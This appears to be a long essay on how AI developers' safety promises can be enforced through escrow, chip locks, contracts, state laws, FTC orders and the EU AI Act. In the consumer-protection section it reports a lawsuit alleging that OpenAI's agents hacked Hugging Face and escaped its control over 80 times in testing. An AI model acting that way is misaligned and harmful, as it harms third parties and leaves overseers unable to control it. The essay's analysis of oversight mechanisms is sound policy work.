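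A smaller developer without $1 billion to spare could pay a surety company to guarantee the sum, as most coal companies do. Surety bonds made up about 76% of the $10.2 billion that coal regulators held in 2017. A surety that pays out can normally recover the money from the company that broke its promise, so the developer would still have a reason to comply. But the surety would probably demand collateral, and it might refuse to cover a start-up with few assets.

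### Chips locked until a condition is met

Locking a developer's chips can prevent a breach instead of making the developer pay for it afterwards. Suppose a developer promises not to train a more capable model until outside testers have approved its safeguards. Its training chips would need a digital licence that only the trustee could issue, and the trustee would issue it once it received the testers' certificate.

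Researchers have proposed hardware that could do part of this job, though mostly to help governments enforce export controls. In 2024, researchers at the American policy institute RAND described "offline licensing", under which a chip does a limited amount of computing before it needs a new licence. In another of their designs, each chip can connect only to a fixed set of others, which allows ordinary use but prevents the largest training runs. These controls would have to resist tampering by the chips' owner, which has physical access to the chips and a lot to gain from bypassing the controls.

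Locking one group of chips does little if the developer can train on another. OpenAI, for example, buys several kinds of computing systems, and described its strategy as building "a resilient portfolio" when it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Cerebras. The contract should therefore cover all the compute a developer owns or rents, and the trustee would need a way to find it. One plan for halting AI progress, which Clark summarised, includes tracking chips' locations and moving compute into a few secure, registered data centres that inspectors would monitor continuously. Two parties to a contract could not impose such a system, though a government could.

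A lock on training also has to distinguish training a model from running it. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and much of that computation looks like answering customers' requests. Locking the training chips would not protect the six-week evaluation, because the model has already finished training by then. To protect the evaluation, the trustee would have to hold the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, and the developer's chips would have to block any other copy from running.

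Who controls a shutdown mechanism matters as much as the technology. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures. These may make its systems safer, but they cannot enforce the company's commitments if the company controls them.

#### Contracts enforced by software

Software could also do some of the trustee's work. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by paying out a digital deposit when a specified event occurs. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes a more general version called a provable contract. Before acting, an AI system must submit a mathematical proof that the action satisfies the contract's rules. A small program on secure hardware checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid.

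Omohundro does not discuss compute escrow, but a provable contract could guard the licence for a group of chips. The contract would suit a rule such as "no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations", because a computer can check the number. It would be much less useful for a rule that requires adequate safeguards, because someone would first have to define "adequate" mathematically. The contract could accept a tester's digital signature instead, but it would then be only as reliable as the tester.

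Omohundro notes that a smart contract has to specify in detail what to do in every situation. Real contracts leave most situations out, which was the starting point of Shavell's argument for damages. If a test became useless, a judge could refuse to enforce the testing requirement, but a program would keep the chips locked. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of stronger commitment devices, and keeping humans in the loop among the possible remedies. For a compute lock, the contract could let any two of the developer, the testing body and the trustee open it together. This would allow sensible exceptions, but it would also let the developer and the testing body release the compute early against the trustee's wishes. To protect outsiders from such a deal, the contract should always require the trustee's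 consent.

### Captured trustees, penalties and bankruptcy

A trustee may side with the developer, especially if the developer chose it, pays it and might hire it again. The contract could fix the trustee's fee in advance and require the testing body's consent before the developer can replace it. Even an honest trustee may hesitate to use a drastic remedy. Wyoming let a bankrupt coal company keep mining without a valid bond, and a government trustee might be as reluctant to take billions of dollars from a developer whose models the government uses. Smaller deductions for smaller breaches would be easier to impose.

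A trustee also has less leverage if the deposit is too small. The Virginia Conservation Network (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Virginia has less leverage over coal companies because it does not hold enough money to restore the mines they might abandon.

The rule against penalties can also apply to a forfeited deposit. A developer that forfeited a $1 billion deposit could sue to recover everything above the testing body's $2 million loss, and would have a good chance in many American courts. The City of Rye had a surety bond posted in advance, but still had to sue the builders and their surety, and lost. A statute could authorise the forfeiture, as federal law does for coal mines. Requiring the trustee to spend the money on carrying out the promise would also help, but an evaluation costs far less than the deposit needed to deter a breach.

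Reserved and locked chips largely avoid this problem, because the developer doesn't pay anything for a breach. Researchers receive the computing time they were promised on the reserved chips, and locked chips stay locked until the developer has done what it promised.

Bankruptcy can interfere with all three uses. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically stops most attempts to seize the debtor's property. Chips that the developer owns usually remain its property even if a trustee controls access to them, so the trustee would probably need the bankruptcy court's permission to take them. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company may want to end the lease once the developer stops paying. A court might also reverse a deposit made shortly before the bankruptcy.

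Under a law Congress passed in 1988, customers can generally keep using software and enforce a related escrow agreement if the supplier goes bankrupt and abandons the licence. No similar rule protects the beneficiaries of a compute escrow. A guarantee from a bank or surety company is safer, because the guarantor pays with its own money and the developer's bankruptcy filing usually does not stop the payment. But the guarantee provides money, so researchers who were counting on 10,000 reserved chips would have to use it to rent others.

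## Orders from regulators

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing can stop a private trustee from taking a developer's chips, but it usually can't stop a government agency from enforcing a safety law, for example by ordering the company to take a dangerous model offline. To collect a fine, however, the agency must wait with the other creditors.

The difference between an order and a fine matters for solvent developers too. If a law punishes a breach only with a fine, the developer can breach and pay, as it can with damages. An order removes that choice, provided that defying it is worse for the developer than obeying it. A legislature can also make a published safety policy binding even though nobody gave the developer anything in return for it.

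### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights.

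The law lets developers decide how strict their frameworks will be. They can also change a framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. On a literal reading, a developer could delete a promised six-week evaluation, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In the release-delay example, the developer gains $400 million by skipping the evaluation, or about $1 million for every two and a half hours of delay avoided. The statute has no rule for counting violations. Even if a court counted each of the 42 missed days separately, the maximum penalty would be $42 million, roughly a tenth of the gain.

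A $1 million penalty can still enforce a duty that costs less than that to perform. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If a summary costs $200,000 to prepare and the state is certain to notice a missing one, a developer that cares only about money will send the summary. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence for later policy, and the penalty is better suited to that aim than to making a developer delay a valuable release.

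Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and the law doesn't expressly empower anyone to make a developer follow its own framework. Whistleblowers can get injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), but those injunctions protect employees from retaliation and don't stop a model's release.

The attorney general may be able to get an order indirectly. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits used in their November lawsuit, claimants can often get an injunction based on a violation of another statute, even if that statute gives them no right to sue. SB 53 restricts who can recover its penalty but doesn't mention injunctions. A developer would answer that the legislature deliberately chose a modest fine, and a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to exclude stronger remedies.

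In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. As of early December 2026, there was apparently no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

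### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so nobody has enforced it yet.

The amendment brought the law closer to California's by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The developer in the example would lose $3 million in less than eight hours of delay, and the original maximum of $30 million in about three days.

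It is less clear whether New York can obtain an injunction under the Act. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed one, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists injunctive relief among the attorney general's powers. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the enforcement clause as authorizing an action to recover civil penalties. The attorney general may not need an injunction clause in the Act, because section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law already lets her ask a court to stop a business's repeated or persistent illegal acts, though a single early release might not qualify.

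Davis Polk notes that a new office within New York's financial regulator will administer the Act and enforce parts of it. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Broken safety claims as deception

Consumer protection law forbids a developer to mislead people about its practices, but doesn't require it to promise anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Most states have similar laws.

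Deception law works best against secret breaches. Suppose a developer's website tells customers that an outside body tests every model for six weeks before release. If the company has quietly stopped the tests, the statement is false and probably deceptive, but the case is much weaker if the company meant what it wrote and later changed its policy openly. A regulator could also have trouble showing that the statement was material, because many subscribers choose a chatbot without considering whether anyone has tested its ability to help with biological weapons.

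California is now testing this theory against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company because its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

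Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

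The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, both of which allow remedies beyond a fine. A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to abate it by removing the hazard or paying for its removal. California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and the courts ordered three companies to pay into a fund for making houses safe. The companies later settled for $305 million.

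The state can also get an interim order more easily than the testing body could. When a statute authorises a government injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant then has to show that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large when a company misleads many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations. At the full $2,500, 160,000 violations would match the $400 million gain from an early release. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could exceed that number if a court counted each misled user as a violation,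 though the court might count far fewer if few people read the policy.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on similar grounds in June 2026. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, disgorgement and an injunction, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Consent orders

Many consumer protection cases end in a consent order, in which a company accepts specific duties without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC investigates, negotiates the terms, publishes them for 30 days of public comment and then makes the order final. The order typically lasts 20 years and requires the company to keep records and report on its compliance.

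If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a federal court for an injunction and penalties of about $53,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. The penalties matter because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. State attorneys general often ask a judge to enter the settlement as a judgment, so that a breach is contempt of court.

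A regulator's order can make a promise more expensive to break. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order forbidding it to misrepresent how it protected users' privacy. The FTC later accused it of breaking that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. It also accepted a second order, which required it to create a privacy committee on its board and have Mark Zuckerberg certify its compliance every quarter.

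A consent order can also require a company to destroy a model. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built from its users' images. Such an order takes away the company's gain without anyone having to calculate it, but it works only if the company hasn't already given copies of the model to others.

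The FTC can release a company from its order, much as a testing body can sell its consent to an early release. In December 2024 it finalised an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. A year later it set the order aside, partly because it judged that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. President Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 had called for a review of earlier FTC orders on that ground.

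The agency still pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. In 2025, for example, it acted against a firm that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when tests on general content found 53% accuracy. So the FTC entered 2026 willing to punish false claims about a product but wary of restricting AI because someone might misuse it. A developer that lied about testing its models would be making a false claim of this kind, but one that tested them badly might not be.

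### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general had authority over its charitable assets and could have challenged its restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for written commitments. California's agreement with the company is binding, according to a *Politico* report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

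Under these terms, the nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also keeps the power to appoint and remove those directors, and the company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

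OpenAI received something valuable in return for its promises, so consideration is not a serious problem here. If OpenAI abolished the committee, California could ask a court to order the company to restore it. Both attorneys general can also use their general powers to supervise charities, which include suing directors who misuse charitable assets. Unlike Musk, neither would have to prove that a particular donation came with conditions.

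The attorneys general can enforce much less when the committee exists but chooses not to act. The undertakings give the committee the power to stop a release but let it decide when to do so. A judge could order OpenAI to let the committee review a model, but would have little basis for ordering the committee to reject it. The attorneys general also had their greatest leverage before the restructuring closed. Unwinding it now would affect investors who relied on the regulators' approval, so a court would probably prefer a narrower remedy.

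### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission can order a developer to take a model off the market, a power that SB 53 does not expressly give anyone. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It may request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

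A provider that refuses these requests can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

| Penalty | Maximum | Length of delay that would cost the developer as much |
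|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 2.5 hours |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 7.6 hours |
| FTC consent order, one violation a day for 42 days | $2.2 million | 5.6 hours |
| EU AI Act, developer with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | 158 days |

A 3% fine exceeds the $400 million gain once the developer's turnover passes about $13.3 billion. If the Commission has only a 1 in 4 chance of discovering the breach and imposing the maximum, turnover has to pass about $53 billion before the expected fine exceeds the gain. A smaller company with an extremely valuable model could still profit from the breach after paying the fine.

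Article 93's clause on compliance measures mentions only Articles 53 and 54. It omits Article 55, which contains the Act's main safety duties for the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security. If a developer skipped a safety evaluation, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but could apparently order safeguards only after evaluating the model itself and finding a serious risk.

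The Commission can also make a voluntary promise binding. Before requesting measures, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can accept the offer in a formal decision and close the case. Suppose the developer in the example offers to hold back its model for six weeks of testing. Once that offer is binding, the developer can't buy a waiver from the testing body, because only the Commission can change the terms. However, the promise would cover only the EU market, so the developer could release the model elsewhere immediately.

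Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to the one in EU competition law, under which Microsoft committed a well-known breach. In 2009 the company promised to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. A 2011 update removed the screen, and about 15 million users did not see it over the next 14 months. The Commission had relied largely on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. It fined the company €561 million in 2013, without having to prove the original competition case.

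A similar fine under the AI Act might be harder to justify. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93 but does not separately mention commitments that a developer offered and the Commission made binding. The Commission could argue that breaking such commitments infringes the Act itself. A safer approach would be to state in each decision that the Commission will request the same measure if the developer breaks a commitment.

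### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, without a dedicated AI law, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. They can also affect use within the United States, because the law generally treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. A company that can't check the nationality of every user may have to withdraw a product altogether. The department can impose these controls without showing that the company broke a promise.

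An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

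The episode took less than half as long as Florida has already waited for a ruling on its request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. However, it was fast partly because the legal safeguards are weak. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets a court strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. A developer can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority, but a judge is unlikely to consider whether the model was really dangerous.

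### Powers to block models in the pending bills

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

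The proposals differ in how much they require before a model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. If approval were required in the release-delay example, the developer would lose $9.5 million for each day it failed to satisfy the regulator. That would give it a strong incentive to cooperate with the evaluation instead of skipping it, but also to put pressure on the regulator.

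The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Evaluators inside a company could discover a breach that outsiders would not see, such as a failure to wait 14 days before using a new model in research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

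Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. The draft, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

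Anthropic's draft would protect developers from arbitrary orders much better than export controls do. But its standard would be very hard to meet in the cases that matter most for safety promises. Few judges would call a catastrophe imminent if it had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The government would also need strong evidence about a model before anyone had finished testing it. A bill could instead let the government block a release because the developer had skipped a test it had promised to run. A court could verify that without estimating the risk.

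### Expertise, capture and misuse

A regulator that deals with AI every day can learn to spot a meaningless test, which a judge who sees one case in a decade probably can't. The regulator can also compare developers and update its rules when a test becomes obsolete. But it depends on developers for much of its information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

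Governments also recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they regulate. Among the contributors to the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how California should implement SB 53, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a regulator without such people would be worse at its job. But officials who expect to work for a developer may hesitate to order it to give up $400 million.

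Politicians can also use these powers for purposes other than safety. In early 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. A president with broad power to block models could similarly pressure a critic, or spare a company whose models the military wanted.

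Court review is the usual protection, and it doesn't have to slow a regulator down. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement. Under those rules, an authority must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards. An American law could similarly let a regulator stop a release for 14 days on its own authority, with a judge's approval required for any longer delay. In the example, a mistaken 14-day order would cost the developer about $133 million, so the law might also have to provide compensation.

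The developer's own promise can limit the regulator's discretion further. A regulator with a general power to block dangerous models has to judge the danger, and it can disguise a political decision as a technical one. If the regulator can only order a developer to complete the six-week evaluation the developer promised, it has to show that the evaluation is incomplete. But it could then do nothing about a developer that had promised very little.

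Court review is weakest when a regulator does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Under SB 53, a breach goes unpunished if the attorney general decides not to sue. American environmental statutes often address this problem by allowing citizen suits. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, someone affected by illegal pollution can give 60 days' notice and then ask a federal court to stop it, unless the government is already pursuing the polluter in court. A similar provision for AI would need a much shorter notice period, because the six-week evaluation would end before the 60 days did.

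## How enforcement changes what developers promise

Citizen suits would make a developer more likely to face a court order when it breaks its own safety policy, but they would also give it a reason to write a weaker policy. A company that fears an order, a fine or a forfeited deposit can leave out the six-week evaluation, or promise it only "where appropriate". This is the main objection to every strong remedy, because courts can only enforce commitments that developers have made.

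### What it costs to make a promise

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise publicly that it will allow a six-week evaluation before its next release. It sees a 10% chance that waiting will cost $400 million, and otherwise expects it to cost almost nothing. It thinks the promise would bring in $20 million of extra business.

A developer can drop a voluntary promise when waiting becomes expensive. Suppose dropping it would do $50 million of damage to the company's reputation. Making the promise then costs $5 million on average, so the developer makes it. If a court would order the developer to wait, the average cost is $40 million, and the developer promises nothing.

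Suppose 100 developers are considering this promise, and none would allow an evaluation without it. If they all make voluntary promises, about 90 evaluations take place. Enforcement improves on that only if more than 90 developers are still willing to promise. However, voluntary promises fail for the releases developers most want to rush, which may include the most capable models.

Enforcement can also make a promise more valuable, as a penalty clause can. A developer would make an enforceable promise if a customer such as a bank would pay enough for it, say $60 million. The objection that enforcement discourages promises is therefore stronger for published policies, which few readers pay for, than for contracts.

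The developer might keep most of the $20 million by promising "rigorous testing" instead of six weeks, if customers don't notice the difference. It might also make a precise promise and then avoid admitting that its conditions apply. According to Williams and Freund, this risk was one of the justifications for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had done so. That incentive existed without any legal sanction, and a court order would strengthen it unless an outsider decided whether the model had reached the threshold.

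### Staff handbooks and company forecasts

Employers have reacted to enforcement by disclaiming their promises. In the 1980s, several American state courts began to treat promises in staff handbooks as binding. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company might have to honour a handbook suggesting it would fire people only for good cause. The court also said that an employer could avoid this with a clear and prominent disclaimer, and many employers then included one.

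In 1995 Congress worried that shareholder lawsuits were discouraging companies from discussing their prospects, so it protected companies from liability in those suits for forecasts that came with meaningful warnings. The accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson later found that computing and pharmaceutical firms published more sales and earnings forecasts after the change.

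Both examples support the objection, but those companies were free to promise nothing. A legislature can limit that freedom by listing the subjects a safety policy must cover, as California did in SB 53.

### One document for the law and another for the public

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and said the older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". In a footnote to version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic says it addresses statutory requirements in "separate compliance frameworks".

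A company could weaken any law that enforces its own policy by taking credit for an ambitious promise in its voluntary document and leaving it out of the legal one. Even if Anthropic had retained its old commitment to pause, California might have been unable to penalise a breach under SB 53.

The state could argue that a voluntary policy is part of a developer's framework, whatever its title. A court might agree, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as the developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The state could also invoke the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban would cover a voluntary promise the company was secretly ignoring, but probably not one it had openly withdrawn.

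There is little evidence that SB 53 caused Anthropic to promise less. The company blamed competition for its decision to drop the pause, which had never been legally binding. The legal document is broader than version 3.0 in one respect, because it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes these subjects, so a developer can't leave them out, but it can still promise very little about each.

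A legislature could extend the legal duty to every safety promise a developer publishes, but companies might then stop announcing uncertain goals. When Anthropic set a goal of outperforming its outside testers at finding jailbreaks, it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It later reported success, but a cautious lawyer would probably have deleted the goal if missing it had been illegal. A milder rule would make the developer list all its published safety promises in the legal document and state which ones it accepts a duty to keep, so that customers and rivals could see which promises were binding.

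### A model of voluntary but binding commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether developers would make promises that expose them to punishment. In this kind of model, strategies that earn more tend to spread because players copy them.

In the model, developers race in pairs. A race takes about 100 rounds at normal speed, and the winner earns a prize of 10,000, which the two share if they finish together. Each round also brings in 4, which the pair share in proportion to their speed. Working safely costs 1 per round. A developer that skips precautions avoids this cost and works 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

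With a 50% chance of disaster for a developer that always skips precautions, the formulas give these average earnings per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips precautions | 76.2 | 38.5 |

With these settings, when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both worked safely. Below that range, the pair earn more by skipping precautions, and above it, safe development spreads without any commitments.

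Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree to it, and each developer follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | Does it offer to commit? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely if the rival also commits, otherwise skips precautions; punishes a rival that cheats |
| Non-punisher | Yes | The same as the enforcer, but never punishes |
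| Cheat | Yes | Skips precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Skips precautions |
| Always safe | No | Works safely |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the enforcer. In the more favourable setting, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer can still win. In the less favourable one, an enforcer has to stop work completely to punish, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which an outside institution punishes cheats with no burden on the developers, and found similar results.

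Developers who openly took risks dominated when the risk was low, enforcers when it was intermediate, and always-safe developers when it was high. Punishing everyone who skipped precautions, whether or not they had promised to work safely, did worse. If punishment was severe and took few resources to impose, developers became too cautious in low-risk races. If it took many resources, many developers still skipped precautions at intermediate risk.

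Commitments work in the model because a developer that refuses to make one earns less. At a 50% risk, a developer that openly takes risks earns 38.5 against an enforcer, because the enforcer skips precautions too. Two enforcers earn 51 each, minus a small cost of committing. This partly answers the main objection, since developers may accept binding promises if their rivals will take precautions only in return.

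But the model can't show whether enforcement makes promises vaguer, because working safely has only one meaning in it. Every breach in the model is also visible after one round, while real developers can cheat in secret or dispute what they promised. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they may not get many races to learn from. Han and colleagues studied pairs, though they expect similar results for larger groups.

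The model's most serious omission is harm to outsiders. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. At a 30% risk, two developers that skip precautions earn 53.9 each per round instead of 51, so this counts as the better outcome. If outsiders' expected losses exceeded the pair's combined gain of 5.8 per round, skipping precautions would be worse overall, and a regulator could not safely leave such developers free to refuse.

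### When a promise becomes useless or harmful

Another objection is that a court might force a developer to keep a promise that no longer makes sense. Contract law has two doctrines for changed circumstances. One is impracticability, under section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. It excuses a promisor if the parties made the contract on the basic assumption that an event would not happen, and that event then makes performance impracticable through no fault of the promisor.

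Frustration of purpose, under section 265, applies when such an event destroys a party's main reason for making the contract, though performance is still possible. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man hired rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill and the procession did not take place, so the man did not have to pay the rest of the rent.

Higher costs alone rarely excuse a party from performing a contract. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran had to sail around Africa, which added about $44,000 to a voyage priced at $306,000. An American appeals court ruled in 1966 that this did not make performance impracticable. By contrast, the California Supreme Court in 1916 excused builders who had agreed to take all their gravel from a certain property, because the remaining gravel lay under water and would have cost ten to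 twelve times the usual amount to extract.

A developer might expect waiting to cost $1 million and then find that it stands to lose $400 million. If the reason is a rival's new model, a court would probably treat even an increase that large as an ordinary market risk. Parties often make contracts to settle who bears a change in costs. If competition excused the developer, the promise would fail in the cases where the testing body most needed it.

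Frustration of purpose would not help the developer much either. If the test questions leak, the testing body's purpose fails, not the developer's, and the developer can still provide access. The developer might also be at fault if it carelessly trained its model on the leaked questions. California courts apply the doctrine strictly. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court held a tenant to his lease of a new-car showroom after the government restricted car sales during the war, because the restrictions had not destroyed the lease's value and he could have foreseen them.

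Even if neither doctrine applies, a judge can still refuse an order because of hardship or harm to the public. California law also lets a court modify or end an injunction after a material change in the facts. A court is therefore unlikely to insist on a plainly useless test, but the developer may lose weeks persuading the court and could still owe damages.

### Ways to make a promise flexible

The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the contract when and how the promise may change. The easiest way is to set an expiry date. If there is a 10% chance each year that a promise will become very expensive, the developer faces a 10% risk over one year and 27% over three, so it should be willing to promise more for a single year. But a developer could delay a dangerous release until the promise expires, so the promise should continue to cover any model already in training on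 that date.

A notice period lets a developer change a commitment, but not immediately. The period should be longer than the delay the commitment requires. If a developer must give 60 days' notice, it gains nothing by trying to cancel a 42-day evaluation when the model is ready, because the notice period would outlast the evaluation. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect, so there may be no notice at all. SB 53 is even looser, because a developer can publish a change up to 30 days after it takes effect.

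Outside approval works better when nobody can predict which changes will be necessary. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold for the second time in just over three months. Under the new text, a model does not meet the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

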